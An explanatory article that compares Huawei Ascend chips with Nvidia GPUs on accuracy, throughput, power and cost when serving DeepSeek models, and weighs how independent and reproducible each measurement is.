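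Zuo and colleagues tested for this by comparing the INT8 model with DeepSeek's official API on 16 benchmarks. The INT8 model scored lower on 11 and higher on five. Its biggest loss was 0.73 points, on a Chinese test of factual questions, and its biggest gain was 2.13 points, on a set of Chinese exams. Its average score across all 16 was about 0.1 points higher. Most of these gaps look like chance. For example, on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition that each model attempted 32 times, the INT8 model gave 758 correct answers out of 960 and the API gave 750.

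For three of the benchmarks, a language model judged whether answers were correct. DeepSeek had used versions of GPT-4 for this, but Zuo and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Qwen graded both systems, so any general leniency or harshness should affect them about equally.

The tests cover knowledge, mathematics, code and following instructions. Zuo and colleagues left out AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, which use open-ended questions and need GPT-4 as a judge, so they could have missed a loss of quality in longer, freer answers. On the tasks they did cover, there is no sign that Huawei sacrificed accuracy for throughput.

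### Two phases, two separate tests

With prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 256, the lengths in Huawei's decode test, the prefill and decode groups could handle very different numbers of requests:

prefill: 96 chips × 5,655 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 133 requests per second

decode: 160 chips × 1,943 ÷ 256 ≈ 1,214 requests per second

The decode group could finish nine times as many requests as the prefill group could supply, so most of the decode capacity would go unused in a complete service with this workload. The two groups would balance only if answers averaged about 2,350 tokens.

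That is a reasonable length for a model that writes out its reasoning, and the layout suits DeepSeek's real traffic much better than the test. In DeepSeek's published day of service, its GPUs computed about 1.6 uncached input tokens for each output token. Huawei's two groups together can process about 1.7 input tokens for each output token. However, longer answers would require larger caches, which would reduce decode throughput to somewhat below 1,943.

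SGLang's two tests could not have run at the same time, because together they needed 104 GPUs and the cluster had only 96.

None of this changes the comparison between Huawei and SGLang much. Huawei's chip reaches about 90% of the H100's throughput in both prefill and decode, so the ratio stays near 90% whatever the mix of prompt and answer tokens. Both sets of figures also leave out losses that appear only when the two phases run together, such as decode chips waiting for a cache to arrive.

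### Electricity and price

The H100 has a maximum rated power of 700 watts. A Huawei chip with 90% of the H100's throughput would have to draw less than about 630 watts to use less electricity per token than an H100 running at maximum power.

A fair comparison of power would also include the network. CloudMatrix384 has 448 switch chips for its 384 NPUs, counting those in the servers and in separate racks. The fast communication that helps Huawei's throughput therefore requires a lot of extra hardware that neither tokens per chip nor tokens per TFLOPS includes.

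LMSYS put the cost of SGLang's output at $0.20 per million tokens, based on 22,282 tokens a second per server. That works out to a rental price of about $2 an hour for each H100, counting only the decode servers. At the throughputs in the main comparison, a 910C would have to rent for less than about $1.80 an hour, including its share of the network, to produce tokens more cheaply than an H100 at $2 an hour.

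## Has anyone independent confirmed the results?

The June 2025 figures come from the companies that built and tuned the system. The best support for them is a test by another Huawei team, which ran DeepSeek's model on the same chip with different software and got a similar decode throughput. DeepSeek and outside engineers have since published tests of Huawei hardware, but they used a newer generation of chips, so their results can't confirm how fast a 910C ran DeepSeek-R1.

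### Who measured what

Huawei designed the chip, the network and the low-level software. Zuo and colleagues in effect rented the machine from their own company, through a Huawei Cloud service called ModelArts Lite. Engineers from SiliconFlow and Huawei tuned the serving engine together. Both companies had an interest in a good result, since Huawei sells the hardware and SiliconFlow sells access to hosted models. However, the paper also reports some results unfavorable to Huawei, such as a lower raw throughput than the H100's and a dispatch rate that drops as the group of chips grows.

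Neither company ran an Nvidia system. Their Nvidia figures come from DeepSeek and the SGLang team, which use the chips but don't make them. Huawei measured its own chip, which could favor it because a manufacturer knows its chip best, but DeepSeek knew the H800 well enough to write its own communication library for it.

### What a rerun would take

Zuo and colleagues describe their test setup, including the number of chips, the placement of experts, the batch sizes and the text lengths. Readers can use these details to check the arithmetic, but the paper's account of the evaluation doesn't include serving code, performance traces or commands for repeating the tests. The Nvidia baselines are more open, to varying degrees.

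| Result | Who measured it | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Huawei and SiliconFlow | Description of the test layout |
| H100 | SGLang team | Open-source program and instructions for a rerun |
| H800 profile | DeepSeek recorded the traces | The traces themselves |
| H800 live service | DeepSeek | One day of summary statistics |

Nobody can rerun DeepSeek's day of live traffic, so that baseline also rests on the word of the company that reported it.

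Even with Huawei's software, a tester would need 160 chips connected by the same fast network to check the decode result. Each of the six prefill groups had only 16 chips, in two servers, and held a full set of experts. Two servers and the right software should therefore be enough to test the prefill figure of 5,655 tokens a second.

The accuracy results are easier to check because Zuo and colleagues took most of their benchmark prompts from two public test collections, simple-evals and OpenCompass, and compared the answers with those from an API that anyone could use.

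### Three versions of the paper

Huawei and SiliconFlow released three versions of the paper in June 2025, each with fewer hardware specifications than the one before. The first gives the 910C's 16-bit peak (752 TFLOPS) and memory bandwidth (3.2 terabytes a second), and lists its 8-bit peak (1,504 TFLOPS) beside the results. The second omits the 752 TFLOPS figure but keeps the bandwidth. The third also omits the bandwidth and calls the chip "Ascend 910" instead of "Ascend 910C".

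The abstract of the third version kept the same throughput and efficiency figures, so readers can still calculate the chip's rated compute by dividing throughput by efficiency. This only recovers the number Zuo and colleagues used, and does not test whether the chip can reach it.

A reader can't recover the memory bandwidth in the same way and needs to get it from one of the earlier versions or another source. Bandwidth matters for decode, where Huawei's lead over SGLang disappears if throughput is divided by bandwidth instead of rated compute.

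The change of name is a smaller problem, because the third version still describes a package of two dies, each with 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores, which matches the 910C. Huawei also kept using the name 910C in its paper on xDeepServe, the serving software behind its cloud service.

### A second measurement from Huawei

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* first appeared in August 2025, and Huawei has since revised it. It reports a peak decode rate of 2,400 tokens a second per 910C at about 50 milliseconds per token, which is the closest thing to a repeat of the June test. The result came from xDeepServe, which has its own serving engine and communication library, so it is more than a second run of CloudMatrix-Infer.

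The test used 144 chips in 18 servers. The team built prompts of 2,000 tokens from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forced every answer to be 2,000 tokens long. The chips finished prefill for all the requests before decoding any of the answers. They then decoded 17,280 requests at once and produced about 345,000 tokens a second in total.

The higher figure is consistent with the June result after adjusting for the share of guessed tokens the model accepted and the length of the texts. At the 70% acceptance assumed in June, xDeepServe would have produced about 2,190 tokens a second per chip, or 2,150 counting a two-millisecond pause between steps. Its texts were also shorter, averaging about 3,000 tokens during decode. Interpolating between the June paper's results for prompts of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens gives roughly 2,180 tokens a second at that length.

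At 70% acceptance, xDeepServe would have missed the June test's 50-millisecond limit, so the two results match less closely than they appear to. The xDeepServe result is still decent evidence that the June decode figure did not depend on one unusual setup. But the two teams were not independent, since five names appear on both author lists, including Zhou Yu, a corresponding author of the June paper. The xDeepServe evaluation also gives no prefill throughput, so it can't confirm the prefill figure of 5,655.

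The same team tried a second layout on all 384 chips of a CloudMatrix384, with attention on 240 chips and the experts on the other 144. Throughput was again 2,400 tokens a second per chip, at about 49 milliseconds per token. The team explains the 49 milliseconds by adding up the times for the parts of a step.

The xDeepServe results on communication are less favorable to Huawei than those in the June paper. Zuo and colleagues timed dispatch at 152 microseconds and combine at 149, with nothing else running. The xDeepServe team used batches of similar size but measured during decoding on 288 dies, where dispatch averaged 234 microseconds and combine averaged 312. Individual combine operations took from 165 to 2,939 microseconds. Together, dispatch and combine took up about 36% of each step.

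Much of that time is probably spent waiting. The team explains that dies finish their attention work at different moments, so the early ones wait during dispatch. When some experts receive more tokens than others, the delay shows up during combine. A separate network test leaves out most of this waiting on both Nvidia's and Huawei's systems, so the real gap between them could be larger or smaller than the isolated timings suggest.

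### Huawei's service under real traffic

xDeepServe also reports figures for a typical production setup, with 64 chips for prefill and 64 for decode. Prompts averaged 13,000 tokens and answers 2,100. Users waited an average of 900 milliseconds for the first token and 34.8 milliseconds for each later one. These are good response times for such long prompts, but the paper gives no matching throughput figure.

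The throughput was very likely well below 2,400 tokens a second per chip. If the prefill chips had matched the June rate of 5,655 tokens a second and reused no stored caches, they could have supplied about 28 requests a second:

64 × 5,655 ÷ 13,000 ≈ 28 requests per second

28 × 2,100 ÷ 64 ≈ 900 output tokens per second per decode chip

Long prompts slow prefill, which would lower this ceiling, while cache reuse would raise it. The team writes in its conclusion that xDeepServe runs DeepSeek models "in production at 2400 tokens/s/chip", but in the evaluation it reports that rate only for tests with fixed text lengths.

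Failures also reduce a live service's throughput, a loss that a short benchmark on healthy hardware doesn't measure. Decode spreads one model over many chips, so a single fault can leave all the others idle. At first, the team restarted the entire cluster whenever a chip failed. It later learned to restart prefill and decode separately, to continue decoding with fewer chips, and to repeat a single step after a brief network fault.

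### Nvidia's figures have moved

Software for Nvidia's chips improved quickly after June 2025. In December 2025, the vLLM project reported 2,200 tokens a second for each H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Members of the vLLM community ran the benchmark on a cluster owned by the cloud company CoreWeave, and the project links to instructions for repeating it. The project didn't give a prompt length or a time per token for the 2,200 figure, so it can't be used to check SGLang's 2,172 for the H100.

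Earlier vLLM benchmarks had shown about 1,500 tokens a second per GPU. Throughput has since risen by nearly half, which the developers credit to better software. That gain is much larger than the 11 to 16% by which Huawei's chip trailed the two best Nvidia decode results in June. With software changing this fast, a comparison from a single month is only limited evidence about the chips.

Newer hardware raised the Nvidia baseline much further. LMSYS reported in September 2025 that each GPU in a GB200 NVL72 processed 26,156 input tokens a second in prefill and produced 13,386 tokens a second in decode, with inputs of 2,000 tokens. The SGLang developers ran attention in FP8 and the experts in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. With 16-bit attention and FP8 experts, they got 18,471 tokens a second in prefill and 9,087 in decode.

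LMSYS reports the faster results as 3.8 times the H100's throughput in prefill and 4.8 times in decode, but its H100 figures date from May 2025. The gain therefore comes from several months of software work and a switch to smaller number formats as well as from the new chip. Without the smaller formats, the ratios are about 2.7 in prefill and 3.3 in decode.

The decode figure also comes with long waits between tokens. Each GPU held 1,408 requests at once, which means about 105 milliseconds per token. According to LMSYS, cutting the batch to 768 reduces throughput by roughly a tenth. That leaves about 12,000 tokens a second at 64 milliseconds per token, around five times the 2,360 that Huawei's 910C produced with prompts of similar length. Users of the Huawei chip would still get tokens somewhat faster, at 47 milliseconds each, partly because Huawei's figure includes multi-token prediction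 and SGLang's does not.

These results are not fully independent of Nvidia, as LMSYS thanks several Nvidia engineering teams for their help. LMSYS also published instructions for repeating the tests, although the developers used an early-access version of one programming tool because the public release still lacked a necessary bug fix.

### Tests of Huawei's newer chips

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, independently tested a recent Huawei chip, the Ascend 950PR, for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. In one test, the chip had to follow a chain of memory addresses. Each read gives the address of the next, so the chip can't work ahead. A read took about 134 nanoseconds when up to 18 copies of the test ran at once, 182 with 56 copies and 391 with 64. The jump after 56 fits a chip with 56 vector cores, where any further copies have to wait for a free core.

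This independent measurement can check a chip's layout without relying on Huawei's documents. But memory delay doesn't measure serving throughput in tokens per second, and the June 2025 paper used a different chip from the 950PR. Shan and Patel also found that Huawei makes many variants of the 950 series, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only some of its dies meet the full specification, so even a serving test on one 950PR might not apply to another.

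DeepSeek now serves its own users on Huawei chips. On 1 December 2026 it released the code it uses for this, the Ascend version of a serving program called DeepInfer. Caixin's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that the system already handles large-scale traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. The article also reports revenue of 118 yuan per card per hour at off-peak API prices, but revenue depends on what DeepSeek charges, so it can't substitute for a throughput figure.

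DeepSeek published throughput charts as well, comparing the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B200. A contributor to the Chinese technology site TMTPost read the values off the charts by eye, so the decode figures in TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* are approximate:

| Requests per chip | Ascend 950DT, tokens/s | B200, tokens/s | Ascend as share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
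| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

This comparison improves on the one from June 2025 in that DeepSeek tested both chips itself, with the same model on 64 cards, the same context of about 130,000 tokens and the same 75% acceptance rate for guessed tokens. DeepSeek made neither chip, but it is not disinterested. Shan and Patel say it can't buy all the computing power it needs and increasingly depends on Huawei to supply it.

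At equal batch sizes, the 950DT is also slower for each user. With 256 requests, the B200 gives each user about 108 tokens a second. The 950DT matches that speed only with somewhere between 64 and 128 requests, when its total throughput is 8,400 to 9,150 tokens a second, or about a third of the B200's with 256. In prefill, the 950DT reaches 36 to 38% of the B200's throughput at every batch size on the chart.

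TMTPost infers that DeepSeek runs about 64 requests per chip in live use. DeepSeek announced live figures of 98,000 tokens for the average input, a wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token, and 138 tokens a second for each user after that. On the chart, the 950DT reaches about 130 tokens a second per user with 64 requests and 210 with 32. However, DeepSeek has not published its number of requests per chip, and its live inputs are shorter than those in the test.

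As in the June 2025 comparison, Huawei's chip trails Nvidia's in raw throughput but leads per unit of rated compute, this time by much wider margins on both measures. At 256 requests, the 950DT produces about 12.3 tokens a second per TFLOPS of rated 8-bit peak (804 TFLOPS), compared with about 6.1 for the B200 (4,500 TFLOPS). These results make the 2025 pattern more plausible, but they can't confirm the earlier numbers because they come from a different chip, a newer model and different software.

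The released code may be more useful than the charts. DeepSeek says other Chinese companies can use it to run its models on their own Ascend cards, so they can measure the throughput themselves. Their results will probably be slightly lower than DeepSeek's, because the public version lacks a hand-written attention routine and runs up to 5% slower overall.
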